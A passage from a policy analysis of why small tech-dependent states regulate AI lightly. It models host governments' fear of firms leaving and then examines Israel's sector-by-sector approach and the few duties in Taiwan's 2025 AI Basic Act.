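|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 25 | More than 15 |
| Larger country: σ = 5% | 50 | 25 | None |
| Less dependent country: R = €1,000m | 10 | 5 | None |
| Weaker exit threat: p = 0.1% | 10 | 5 | None |
| Local harm: H = €30m, σ = 100% | 30 | 25 | None |

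A country's small size reduces σ, the share of the rule's benefit that falls at home, while its dependence on the tech sector raises R, the revenue at stake. The country in the second row has just as much revenue at stake but adopts the rule because more of the benefit falls at home.

The last row helps distinguish severe risks from ordinary harms. Faulty hiring software mostly hurts people in the country where employers use it, so a small state gets nearly the full benefit of regulating it. The damage from an AI-assisted biological attack could spread across the world, so much of the benefit of preventing one would go to other countries. A small state may also be unable to change how a foreign developer trains its models. Its rule would then prevent very little harm, and H would be close to zero. The model therefore predicts more rules on local uses of AI than on advanced AI models.

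### When the whole EU shares a rule

An AI company cannot escape the EU AI Act by moving from Dublin to Amsterdam, or by leaving Europe if it still wants European customers, because the Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever their makers are based. If this reduces p from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, the expected revenue loss falls to €2.5 million. The €10 million of avoided harm outweighs that loss on its own, so the rule passes.

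A host government could still oppose a common rule, because a rule that makes a company less profitable throughout Europe reduces tax revenue in the country where it books those profits, even if the company doesn't move. Culpepper notes that American technology companies came to depend on the Irish government to fight for their interests in EU negotiations. The dependence is therefore mutual, and those negotiations are an obvious place to look for its effects.

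Competition can also shift to enforcement. Although the law is the same in every member state, the host has a reason to enforce it less strictly. Suppose strict enforcement would avoid another €400 million of harm worldwide, 1 percent of it at home, but would create a 0.2 percent chance of losing the same €5,000 million. The state compares €4 million of avoided harm at home with an expected loss of €10 million, so it enforces strictly only if it expects to gain more than €6 million from being trusted.

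That incentive depends on whether moving would change who enforces the law. Under EU data protection law, a firm that moves its main EU base to another member state also changes its lead authority. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can act against a product on sale in its own country even if the maker is based elsewhere, and the Commission supervises model developers wherever they are. So competition over enforcement should be weaker for AI than for data protection.

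### Would the firms really leave?

In the example, the rule is worth adopting if p is 0.1 percent but not if it is 0.5 percent, and nobody can measure a change that small in the chance that Microsoft leaves Ireland. A company only needs to persuade officials that the higher figure is plausible, and they have no good way to check, so structural power still depends partly on lobbying.

Companies may not carry out their threats to leave. Regan and Brazys (2018) argue in *Celtic Phoenix or Leprechaun Economics?* that Silicon Valley companies came to Ireland for direct access to the European labour market as well as for low taxes. A company that left would have to replace or relocate thousands of skilled workers. A government can also combine a strict AI rule with something the company wants, such as faster building permits, and the company will weigh both when deciding whether to stay.

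Woodgate's working paper, which disputes Bohle and Regan's account of Ireland, separates growth based on foreign companies' real exports from growth based on profits booked in shell companies. Booked profits are easier to move than offices, but moving patents would not help a company avoid an AI rule that applied wherever it sold its products. The company would be moving out of anger or to frighten other governments, at some cost to itself. A threat to move profits over AI rules therefore seems less believable than the ease of moving them implies, and tax changes are a much more likely reason to move them.

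### Do governments calculate this way?

Governments may act as if they had estimated σ and p, even if they never do so explicitly. Ireland's dispute with the EU over Apple is suggestive evidence of this. The Irish government spent years contesting a decision that entitled it to collect back tax from the company. Fear of losing future investment would explain this, but so would a wish to keep control of national tax policy, which the EU was also challenging.

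The model is probably wrong about political blame. Journalists can name a company that leaves and count the lost jobs, but they can't report an accident that a rule prevented. Ministers who want to win the next election may therefore give too much weight to R and too little to H. A deepfake scandal could temporarily reverse this, as Culpepper's work on public attention would predict.

The model also treats concentrated and dispersed revenue alike. If ten companies each paid €500 million and each had the same 0.5 percent chance of leaving, the expected loss would still be €25 million. But the state would almost never lose all ten at once, whereas losing a single company that paid the full €5,000 million could cause a budget crisis. A cautious government would give up more than €25 million to avoid that risk, so the model understates the pressure on Ireland in particular.

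G is the hardest to test because it fits both strict and lenient rules. Anyone can explain a strict rule afterwards by supposing that the state valued trust, and a lenient one by supposing that it feared companies would leave. Testing G requires saying in advance which outcomes would count against it.

### What each kind of dependence predicts

| Kind of dependence | Prediction | Evidence against it |
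|---|---|---|
| Profits that a few foreign firms book in the country (Ireland) | The government argues for lighter EU duties on those firms. Enforcement is gentlest where the Irish regulator has the leading role. | Irish regulators start major cases on their own initiative, or treat these firms no differently from others. |
| Chip manufacturing and foreign demand for chips (Taiwan) | Chipmakers have little reason to fight rules on AI products, so dependence has little direct effect on them. Export controls follow American wishes more closely. | Chipmakers campaign against duties on AI products and win. |
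| Many exporting start-ups with foreign investors (Israel) | The government avoids duties that foreign buyers do not already demand, and regulates local harms one sector at a time. | Israel adopts general duties stricter than those in its main export markets. |
| Regional headquarters and wide use of AI (Singapore) | The government invests in tests and guidance that buyers abroad will recognise. It makes rules binding mainly where harm is local and visible. | Singapore imposes costly duties on resident AI developers over their objections, or shows no interest in foreign recognition. |
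| A young software sector and a digital state (Estonia) | The government wants light duties for start-ups but strict security for public systems. | Estonia seeks heavier EU duties on small firms, or tolerates weak safeguards in its own services. |

Dependence also predicts that all five states will have few binding duties for developers of the most advanced models, but this is a poor test of its effect because much larger countries outside the EU lack such duties too.

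Ireland's enforcement of two laws could help test whether dependence on technology companies makes a government lenient. Ireland has enforced data protection law as lead authority for large technology companies, and it now enforces an AI law that gives the host country less control. The companies and revenue at stake are largely the same under both laws. If fear of losing that revenue makes Ireland lenient, the leniency should be clearer in data protection than in AI. Equal leniency in both would suggest another cause, such as a shortage of staff.

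## Why does Israel regulate AI sector by sector?

Israel has no general AI law. Existing regulators, such as the banking supervisor and the health ministry, each decide whether AI in their own field needs new rules, and the government's policy is for them to prefer guidance to binding duties. Officials openly link this approach to the strength of the high-tech sector, which provides more than half of Israel's exports. But exporters' need to follow foreign rules, the importance of defence and a run of unstable governments could each have led to a similar policy.

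### From an innovation plan to an AI policy

Israeli AI policy began as industrial policy. In August 2021, the government passed Resolution 212, a plan to promote innovation, high-tech growth and technological leadership, and asked the innovation ministry to prepare a national AI plan. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this resolution and Resolution 173 of February 2023 provided the means for the state's work on AI regulation and ethics.

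The ministry published a draft policy for public comment in November 2022. A month later, according to the guide to Israeli AI law in the directory Legal 500, the Justice Ministry issued an opinion that developers can usually train models on copyrighted material without permission. Developers had this reassurance about copyright a year before the government settled its policy on the harm AI might do.

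*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology in December 2023, identifies seven problems, including discrimination, hidden use of AI and uncertainty over who is liable when a system causes harm. Most are ordinary harms from products, and the ministry left the most advanced models for future work. It asked each regulator to assess whether its sector needed AI rules, and preferred this to "broad horizontal legislation", meaning one law for every sector. Under the policy, regulators should weigh risks against benefits, test rules in pilots, use voluntary standards where possible and stay consistent with leading countries. The government should periodically check whether a general law has become necessary.

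The ministry also adapted ethical principles from the OECD. They don't bind companies or regulators, and the ministry does not want courts to use them to interpret the law. The first principle calls for AI "to promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation", and the ministry added the words about Israeli leadership.

The ministry consulted companies, academics and civil society, along with the Innovation Authority. Its English summary doesn't record what each group asked for. But the text hardly changed on the central question of whether to have a general AI law. The draft already rejected one, according to law.co.il's *Israel Innovation Authority Publishes Draft Policy for Regulation and Ethics*. The final version kept the draft's principles and added to them, according to a law firm's note to clients, AYR's *A final version has been published of the Israeli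 Government’s document* (2023). Companies that opposed a general law therefore had nothing to gain on that point from the consultation. They may have persuaded officials earlier, or officials may have needed no persuading, as Lindblom's account of business power would predict.

### Who regulates, and with what powers

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a three-level structure for regulating AI in Israel. Existing regulators, at the bottom, keep their current legal powers. A coordination centre above them advises them, maps how companies use AI and represents Israel in international forums. A steering committee of senior officials, including some from the Innovation Authority and the privacy regulator, guides the centre. Neither the centre nor the committee can punish a company or order a regulator to act.

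The case for regulating ordinary harms sector by sector is fairly strong. A banking supervisor already inspects lenders and knows how they judge borrowers, and it can revise its guidance faster than parliament can amend a statute. A tool that reads medical scans also needs different safeguards from one that recommends films. The innovation ministry warns that a broad duty to explain AI decisions could be technically complex and expensive, and in many low-risk uses hardly anyone would read the explanation.

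The main weakness of the sector-by-sector approach is regulators' limited capacity. IAPP doubted that any regulator except the privacy authority had the skills to write AI guidance for its sector, let alone enforce it. Some may avoid enforcement altogether because no statute clearly gives them authority over AI. IAPP expected the policy to have only "a marginal impact" and thought that contracts with foreign customers would do more to make Israeli companies careful.

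Regulators with clear powers can be forceful. In 2026, Israel's electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centres for four months while it reconsidered its rules. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that this froze dozens of planned server farms, and that shares in one developer, Mega Or, fell by 22 percent in a month. The decision had nothing to do with AI safety, but it suggests that Israeli regulators are sometimes willing to upset AI investors.

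### Privacy law and the courts

The Privacy Protection Authority comes closest to a general AI regulator because so many AI products process personal data. In April 2025, it published a draft guideline on how the Privacy Protection Law applies to training and using AI systems. According to Legal 500, the authority's guidelines require companies that collect personal data for AI processing to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system. They also strongly encourage letting people appeal important automated decisions to a human.

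The draft is strict about scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. A developer would need the consent of the people the data is about and would have to follow each website's terms of use. The Legal 500 guide predicts that the authority will revise the text before it becomes binding. The text was still a draft in mid-2026, more than a year after it was published.

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, amended the Privacy Protection Law in 2024. Spokes Wiki's *Israel AI Regulation Overview* reports that the amendment strengthened the privacy authority's enforcement powers and allows fines in the millions of shekels, though this brief online reference is weaker evidence than the statute itself. Higher fines give companies a reason to take the authority's view of AI seriously even while its guideline is a draft. But they don't address a model that helps someone plan an attack without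 misusing personal data.

Judges have created some of the clearest duties. The Supreme Court has ruled that companies must tell consumers when they are talking to a chatbot. In March 2026, in a case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan, it barred public authorities from letting automated systems make decisions that affect individual rights. It also held that relying on unchecked AI output can amount to negligence. Both rulings address ordinary harms. Judges don't have to attract investment, which may be one reason they have gone further than ministers.

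### A credit-scoring tool at an Israeli bank

Suppose an Israeli start-up sells a bank software that predicts which loan applicants will repay. The software counts as AI under the financial sector's working definition, quoted by Legal 500, which covers systems whose output may affect customers or the regulated firm. But meeting that definition doesn't mean the software requires a licence or a compulsory test, because Israel has no binding rules specific to AI.

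When a bank uses a start-up's AI tool, the banking supervisor oversees the bank but has no direct authority over the start-up. The supervisor's Directive 364 requires the bank to manage technology, security and cyber risks. The bank will probably pass some of these requirements on to the start-up by contract, for example by insisting on the right to audit the software. If the start-up trained the tool on past customers' records, privacy law also applies, including the 2017 data security regulations.

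The tool might also reject an applicant because of her postcode, when most people in her neighbourhood belong to a minority. The ministry's 2023 policy warns about almost exactly this. She could sue under a 2000 law against discrimination in products and services. But no general law obliges the bank to reveal every use of AI, so she might not know that the software had affected the decision, and it would be even harder to prove what it did.

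If a court found both the bank and the start-up negligent, she could recover the full amount from either. The court would then divide the cost between them according to how much each was to blame.

Israeli law mostly applies after harm has occurred, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk AI require checks beforehand. If a start-up with a lending product also sells it in the EU, it will have to make those checks, so Israeli borrowers may get a safer product without an Israeli rule. A start-up that sells only in Israel doesn't have this reason to make them.

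The rules also change with the customer. An insurer must follow a 2016 circular on cyber risk, while a payment company must follow a directive from the securities regulator. If the start-up adapted the software to rank job applicants, financial supervision would no longer apply. Israel has no specific rules on AI in hiring, only general employment and anti-discrimination law. The Legal 500 advises clients to adopt standards similar to those in California or New York City, so Israeli lawyers are partly filling the gap with American law.

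### Products that fall between regulators

Consumer, privacy and negligence law apply to a companion chatbot for teenagers, but no sector regulator is responsible for testing it before children use it, because it doesn't fall under banking, medical devices or education. The coordination centre can point out this gap and suggest that someone fill it.

Sexual deepfakes raise a similar problem, since people can make and share them without dealing with any regulated industry. Knesset members have proposed bills on deepfakes, but none had become law by mid-2026, so Israel had no counterpart to the EU's new ban.

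The 2023 policy covers the private sector and excludes government use of AI. A separate guide for public bodies, published in May 2026, calls for active human intervention to catch errors and bias.

Advanced models are the largest gap, because no sector regulator is responsible for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Israel could ask foreign developers to report serious incidents, or could itself test models before ministries buy them, even without influence over how those developers train their models. But under sector-by-sector regulation, nobody has a clear duty to do either.

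### The Innovation Authority's argument

The Israel Innovation Authority makes the most candid official case for flexible rules in its draft strategy of April 2026, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI*. The Authority warns that rules significantly stricter than the American ones "will push companies to develop and test products elsewhere". This is the fear of lost investment that Lindblom and Block described.

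The authority thinks unclear rules would be just as damaging. It recommends an approach close to the American and British ones, with frequent updates and flexible conditions for developing products at home. Finished products would have to meet the rules of every major export market.

The passage's evidence that strict rules do harm is thin. It names no company that left a country because of AI regulation. It blames regulation for slow adoption in Europe, where only 20 percent of EU companies use AI. But the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect when Eurostat published that figure in December 2025. In Israel, which has no AI law, the share is not much higher, with 28 to 30 percent of businesses actively using AI, according to Legal 500. The surveys may define use differently, but the comparison gives little support to the claim that regulation is the main obstacle.

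The authority's preferred tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision while the regulator works out what the rules should be. The authority says European sandboxes mainly help companies comply with existing rules. The authority's model is Israel's National Drone Initiative, which had 11 companies in its latest round and led to draft regulations for licensing autonomous airspace. A regulator can learn a lot from a sandbox, but mostly from the companies it will later have to regulate.

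Some of the authority's proposals would add rules. It wants dedicated safety certification for robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, developed with foreign regulators, because Israeli companies will struggle to lead in these fields without it. Here, dependence on the tech sector favors stronger regulation, as expected from the argument about foreign buyers' trust. This applies where physical accidents are easy to imagine and buyers want proof of safety.

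All of this is advice from an agency that exists to promote high-tech. Regulators don't have to follow it, and the authority labelled the document a "Draft for Industry Comments".

### The AI Directorate and the 2026 election

In September 2025, the government created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. Its head, Erez Askal, is a reserve brigadier general who once commanded Unit 9900, a military intelligence unit that works with satellite and other imagery. The cabinet approved a national AI programme on 16 June 2026 (Israel National News, *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post expected the Directorate to help Israel regulate AI while avoiding "over regulation which stifles innovation".

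Setting up the office required NIS 120 million and 20 posts, according to The Jerusalem Post. Globes gives a 2026 budget of NIS 3 billion, which presumably includes the programme's spending on AI processors. In August, the Directorate presented plans for AI lessons in schools, a quantum computer and the purchase of up to 100,000 Nvidia processors, but none of the measures Globes describes is a safety rule.

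Critics called the plan "too little and too late". Globes counts it as the fourth national AI plan in seven years and compares it with a proposal last year by a committee led by Jacob Nagel, a former defence official, to spend NIS 25 billion over five years. The finance ministry's budget department thinks some of the new plan's declarations are unfounded. A Knesset research summary records a similar complaint that the earlier national programme's limited scope keeps Israel from becoming as strong in AI as it is in cybersecurity.

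These critics mostly mean that Israel is slow to build AI. They say little about how slow it is to make AI safe, which worries privacy lawyers more than it worries the business press. If they got their way, Israel would have more computing power and perhaps its own language model, but no new requirement to test them.

In a speech in November, Askal talked about trust and called for AI with clear responsibility for how it operates and what results it produces, but the speech was mainly about sovereignty and the fear that foreign companies will control the systems the country runs on. A new national institute under the Directorate will choose practical problems, such as traffic on a motorway, and identify the main barrier to solving each one. i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026) lists regulation as one of four possible barriers, along with data, technology and process.

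The Directorate's future is unclear. October's election gave neither Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc nor the main opposition a majority, according to ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026). On 6 December, Gadi Eisenkot told the president that he had formed a government, though it still had to win a confidence vote in the Knesset (Globes, *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t*, 2026). No AI bill seems to have advanced since September. In mid-2026, Legal 500 expected more guidance from individual regulators over the following year and no comprehensive law.

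### Does defence explain the lack of a general law?

Israel's defence ministry is deeply involved in AI policy. Its research directorate belongs to the forum that ran the national programme from 2021, and some of the AI Directorate's staff came from the ministry. The Israel Innovation Authority says the country relies on technological leadership for its defence. A government that holds this view may believe that restricting AI developers would also restrict the army.

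The policy documents exempt defence by leaving it out. The 2023 policy covers private companies, and under the 2025 programme the responsible bodies handle defence "separately". Israel has no general AI law, so the army needs no exemption from one. The documents give civilian regulators no role in judging military AI, including the risks from faulty targeting systems.

A general civilian law would not have to change that. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Israel could copy the exclusion. Products with both military and civilian uses are harder to deal with, such as a vision system that guides an army drone and later a delivery robot. The Israel Innovation Authority wants more technology to move from the military to civilian companies in this way. The defence sector might therefore resist duties that apply during a system's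 development, but it would have little reason to oppose rules for software that sorts CVs.

Foreign suppliers may currently constrain military AI more directly than Israeli civilian regulators do. The authority lists suppliers' restrictions on defence uses as a risk to Israel's computing supply and mentions that Microsoft has already imposed some.

### Exporters and foreign rules

The Israeli government argues that a national AI law might not match foreign rules as they changed, and exporters would then have to comply with both. IAPP sums up the government's reasoning as "the time is not ripe yet". That was sensible in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act, and later events partly support it. If Israel had copied the 2024 Act, it would have had to choose in 2026 between amending its law and leaving Israeli companies with earlier deadlines than European ones.

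A country can make its AI rules compatible with foreign ones and still pass a general law. South Korea also exports a lot of technology, and its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Israel's choice of which foreign rules to match matters more. The Innovation Authority gives priority to matching the United States, which has no general federal AI law to copy.

Israel has no rule on hiring software that matches the EU's, although one would cost Israeli exporters of such software little. A wish for compatibility with EU rules can't alone explain its absence. Officials may be reluctant to burden companies that sell only in Israel, or the responsible regulator may not have got round to writing a rule.

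### Coalition politics

Unstable governments explain much of the delay. Netanyahu asked two experts for a national AI plan in 2018, and they finished it in 2019. Repeated elections held it back until 2020, and it then failed amid the political upheaval, according to Globes. A long statute would have been hard to pass in the same years. Guidance doesn't need a majority in the Knesset, so it appeals to a weak coalition.

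Politics explains the policy's content less well. The innovation ministry published the draft before Netanyahu returned to office in December 2022, and his government adopted its principles a year later. The two coalitions disagreed about much else, but neither wanted a general AI law. Before the 2026 election, Naftali Bennett, a rival of Netanyahu, set up an AI committee whose declared aim was also to make Israel a leader in AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy*.

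Politicians of every party may agree because they depend on the same industry, or because they all think the sectoral approach works better. If Eisenkot's government takes office and introduces binding duties on AI companies, both explanations will look weaker, and which parties govern will matter more than it has so far.

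## Why does Taiwan's AI law impose so few duties?

Taiwan has passed a general AI law, which Israel has so far avoided, but companies selling AI have little more to comply with in Taiwan than in Israel. The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, places nearly all its duties on the government and contains no fines. Ministries must promote AI, assess its risks and decide by January 2028 which rules their sectors need.

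Taiwan's AI law imposes few duties partly because the main parties all wanted to build an AI industry, and partly because Taiwan has a custom of passing "basic acts", which state principles and leave duties to later laws. The chip industry's influence explains less, since the industry had little to lose from a stricter law and played no visible part in writing this one.

### From first draft to final vote

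*人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章, 2026), an article on the Act and intellectual property, traces the law's history from May 2019, when a group of legislators proposed the first AI bill. In March 2024 the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, proposed its own draft and urged the cabinet to follow. KMT legislators promised industrial upgrading, heavier penalties for technology crimes and better protection of personal data, Taipei Times (2024) reported.

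The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body for science policy, released the government's draft on 15 July 2024. TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024) describes 18 articles that offered rewards and tax breaks for AI research and directed the government to set up labelling, disclosure and accountability mechanisms. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a civil society group, wanted the draft to go further, arguing that people are fully protected only when the law recognises their rights and a workable system holds someone accountable for those rights.

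The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet in October 2024, and the cabinet took ten months to approve a bill. In February 2025, the cabinet handed the work to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. According to 章, the cabinet reasoned that AI raised questions of national security and high-risk uses, and that the ministry already handled risk management and data governance.

Legislators meanwhile filed as many as 14 versions of their own (Chuang and Kuo, *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*). Two committees met on 4 August 2025, still without a cabinet bill, and agreed on only the title and three provisions. These committed the government to promoting AI technology, offering incentives to industry and sharing data for AI training (Taipei Times, 2025). The committees left every clause on risk to talks between the parties. The result gives a fair idea of the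 members' priorities, although subsidies are easier to agree on than duties in any parliament.

The cabinet approved its 17-article bill on 28 August. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) was in the minority in parliament, so the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) could decide the final text. Parliament passed the Act, with 20 articles, on 23 December 2025.

### What the cabinet and parliament changed

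K&L Gates' *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025) compares the cabinet's bill with the 2024 draft, and 章 identifies who sponsored several of parliament's changes.

| Provision | What happened to it | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| National security as a reason to restrict AI | Cabinet added it | Cabinet |
| Exemption of research from liability rules until real-world testing or use | Cabinet added it | Cabinet |
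| NSTC as the central authority | Parliament added it | KMT and TPP, over DPP objections |
| National AI strategy committee | Parliament added it | Ko Ju-chun (KMT) and others, despite the cabinet's doubts |
| Priority for new technology where laws conflict | Parliament added a softened version | Ko and others |
| Intellectual property as a guiding principle | Parliament dropped it | Wan Mei-ling and others had proposed it |
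| Standards, verification and traceability mechanisms | In the cabinet's bill but not in the Act | No named sponsor of the removal |

The last change matters most for safety. According to PPC Land, the cabinet's clause would have let agencies create these mechanisms through laws or guidelines, to make AI decisions easier to check and control. The Act keeps parts of this idea by requiring the Ministry of Digital Affairs to provide or recommend evaluation tools and the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses. But it no longer mentions traceability, which investigators need after an accident.

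Ko's clause on conflicting laws went furthest in favouring industry. The original version required the state to protect new technology first and amend other laws if necessary. The final Article 11 requires officials to favour new technology and services when they interpret conflicting rules, provided they respect the Act's principles. 章 doubts that this can achieve much, because a specific statute such as the Copyright Act takes precedence over a general one. The article also requires the government to "provide" fair use of copyrighted works for AI training, which 章 thinks only parliament or the courts can do.

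The parties also argued over penalties for AI developers and users, and left penalties out of the law. 章 considers that omission a smaller flaw than the lack of specific rights for people affected by AI.

### What the Act requires

Taiwan's AI law, the *人工智慧基本法* (Presidential Office, 2026), sets out seven principles to guide the government's promotion of AI, including human autonomy, safety, transparency and non-discrimination. The government must fund AI as far as its budget allows, support the industry through subsidies, investment or tax breaks, and publish a yearly report on the results. It must also assess the risks of any AI it uses, and it has two years to bring existing laws into line with the Act.

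The NSTC is the central authority and provides staff for the strategy committee, while the Ministry of Digital Affairs writes the risk classification. Each sector's regulator then decides what to do about AI in its field, much as in Israel, but Taiwanese regulators have a common method and a deadline.

Article 5 comes closest to imposing a duty on companies. It requires clear warnings on products that a ministry classifies as high-risk, but the Act sets no penalty for omitting them. The Act does not require developers of advanced models to test for dangerous capabilities before release or to report serious incidents afterwards. It covers severe risks and ordinary harms together in general terms and leaves the hard choices about both to ministries.

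### Classifying a hiring tool

The Ministry of Digital Affairs published the first version of the risk classification, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July. It sets out a procedure for officials, with forms to fill in, but does not list high-risk products.

If employers start using software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the Ministry of Labour would probably be the regulator. Its officials would first fill in an inventory form describing what the software does, which AI techniques and data it uses, and whom it affects, including rejected applicants. Each use gets its own form, so a chatbot that answers employees' questions would need a separate one.

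Next, the officials check the software against 20 types of risk, grouped into design flaws, problems in use and effects on society. Discrimination and unexplained decisions clearly apply. Over-reliance does too, since a busy recruiter may never look at the candidates the software ranks last.

The officials then judge whether any of these risks could seriously harm national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment. They must ignore existing laws and safeguards at this point, and they don't have to wait for harm to occur. An annex gives systematic discrimination in recruitment as an example of serious harm to fundamental rights. The hiring tool would therefore probably count as high-risk, even though Taiwan's employment law already applies to it. If the officials can't decide, they must monitor the software and assess it again later.

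Regulators wait until the last step to check how well existing rules cover the risk. If they find gaps, they can help the industry write its own code of conduct, require disclosure, or require approval and outside audits before use. They can ban a use if it threatens to cause one of the harms in Article 5 and no available technology can control the risk. For a high-risk tool, they must at least require warnings and settle who is liable and how injured people get compensation.

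The form also has a space for whether a new measure might hold back innovation, and officials must consider the downsides of not using AI at all. Under this procedure, a ministry could require yearly audits of hiring software or settle for a warning label and an industry code. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets the duties for such software in the law itself.

The high-risk category could become very wide. The annex gives at least one example of serious harm for each of the 20 types of risk, from cyberattacks to the electricity used in AI training. If half the uses in a sector count as high-risk, its regulator has a good reason to keep the consequences of that label mild.

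The list includes severe risks from advanced models. One type covers dangerous capabilities such as deception and acquiring resources autonomously, and gives help in obtaining controlled dangerous substances as an example. Another covers AI agents that exceed their authority. Israel's 2023 policy left the most advanced models for later, so Taiwan has gone further on paper. But the procedure starts from uses in an industry that a ministry already oversees. A health official who notices that a foreign chatbot could help someone make a pathogen might still have no power over its developer.

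Government agencies have to follow the framework, but companies don't. Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that only later rules based on the framework will bind developers and users of AI. The framework also excludes military AI.

### Testing in Taiwan

The Ministry of Digital Affairs has set up a testing centre for AI products and systems. Its methods draw on international ISO standards, the American NIST risk framework and EU guidance on trustworthy AI, according to 章. The centre is meant to help ministries recognise high-risk uses, but its role is advisory. The Act doesn't oblige developers to submit models to the centre or give it power to stop a release.

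In October 2023, a Taiwanese research institution withdrew a language model it had adapted for traditional Chinese, apparently because the model had produced controversial content. Routine testing might catch this kind of problem. The Control Yuan, a state watchdog, investigated whether the government was doing enough about training data, computing power and testing. Its first finding was that TAIDE, the state's own language model project, had only 58 training datasets from the public sector. More Taiwanese text might well improve a model's answers, but someone would still have to check the answers before release.

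### The first months of implementation

The ministry had aimed to publish the classification in the first quarter of 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so it was at least three months late. Parliament had also passed resolutions alongside the Act that required assessments of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender within three months, and the ministry met that deadline, releasing them on 22 March. The human rights report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, points out that existing laws on personal data and employment still apply to AI, and leaves further measures to each regulator.

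The cabinet set up the strategy committee in March, with Premier Cho Jung-tai as chair. At its first meeting, on 23 June, the committee approved a national AI development guideline in principle. *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026) reports that Cho presented its aim as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that reflects Taiwanese data and democratic values. Cho also gave government agencies until July to assess the risks of their own AI use and a year to set up internal controls, according to Focus Taiwan.

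The health ministry issued guidelines on generative AI for medical institutions on 29 May. The labour ministry was still working on guidance for employers, and the communications regulator was still working on guidance for the media. Financial firms have had guidelines since June 2024, before the Act existed. None of these imposes any binding new duty related to AI, and Tseng's survey of the Act's first months includes no sector rule that does.

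Tseng, a partner at the law firm Lee and Li, still thinks the financial guidelines work as a de facto standard of care, because supervisors are likely to refer to them in audits and licensing decisions. That seems right for a bank, which has to get along with its supervisor for decades, but less convincing for a software start-up that no sector regulator inspects.

### Did chipmakers shape the law?

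With so little at stake in rules on AI use, the chip industry seems to have stayed out of the debate. 章 traces clauses to legislators, parties and ministries, but never to a chip company. Chuang and Kuo, writing for DIGITIMES, a trade publication that follows the chip industry closely, describe disputes over penalties, duplicated offices and which agency should be in charge. Both accounts could have missed private lobbying, though it is hard to see what a chipmaker would have asked for.

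Ko, who led the push for the law, did bring up chips, arguing that global AI would be impossible without Taiwan's chips and engineers. He then called for innovation beyond the island's "protective mountain range", according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025). The phrase refers to the popular image of TSMC and its neighbours as mountains that shield the nation. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* expresses a similar hope of moving past the "semiconductor advantage" into software.

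Chip dependence may therefore have favoured a light law indirectly. Politicians who worry about relying on one industry want a second one, and they are reluctant to burden it while it is small. They can be reluctant even if no company threatens to leave. This motive differs from the fear of lost investment that Lindblom and Block described, because the government is protecting companies it hopes will develop.

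The choice of authority may also help explain why the law imposes so few duties. The opposition put the NSTC in charge, although the cabinet had moved the bill to the ministry that deals with risk. At a parliamentary hearing in late 2024, the NSTC's minister answered questions about the delayed AI bill and also promised to keep TSMC's most advanced process in Taiwan until 2028, according to BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site. A body with that job is likely to see AI as an industry to develop.

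Taiwan's chip industry could also be a reason for stronger rules. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026) argues that Taiwan's place in the supply chain makes it important to show foreign governments and companies that they can trust its AI governance. But foreign buyers can judge TSMC's chips by testing them, and they can learn little about Taiwanese AI software from a law that imposes no duties on developers.

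### The pull of industrial promotion

Mok and Chu report that the government's draft 2026 budget included more than NT$30 billion (about US$950 million) for a programme to make Taiwan an "AI island", and that the total could exceed NT$100 billion over several years. The money would support fields such as robotics, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips.

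Promoting AI had support across party lines. The DPP government proposed incentives for AI, and the KMT mainly complained that the government was moving too slowly. One TPP bill would have required AI developers to disclose information about their systems, but the party also wanted incentives for companies that shared data. According to 章, the Act included the incentives but not the disclosure duty.

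A government can promote an industry while regulating it, as South Korea does with its binding AI law. Taiwan's wish to build an AI sector explains why no large party fought for duties on developers, but not why Taiwan passed a law with so few duties instead of waiting or writing a narrower, binding one.

### Disinformation and security threats from China

Fear of Chinese interference might have led to a much stricter law. It influenced at least the wording: the cabinet cited national security when it changed the lead ministry, and then added national security to the bill. The risk classification has a separate type for "cognitive warfare", the use of propaganda and false information to weaken a society. Its examples include AI-generated disinformation that distorts democratic decisions and false emergency instructions that cause deaths.

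These additions produced no new duty for AI companies. One reason may be that a propagandist working for a hostile state can run an open model abroad and ignore a Taiwanese labelling rule. Labels on legitimate content might help viewers a little, but Taiwan would need to deal with the platforms that spread the fakes.

Security concerns can also favour promoting AI. The Control Yuan treats sovereign AI and good data as essential to the survival of Taiwan's culture and values. A government that accepts this has a security reason to fund local models, and may worry that strict rules would leave Taiwanese users with foreign ones.

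### A law of principles

The basic-act tradition would explain why the law has no fines, and the parties clearly took that tradition seriously. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reports that DPP legislators objected to naming the NSTC as the authority because basic laws don't usually specify one.

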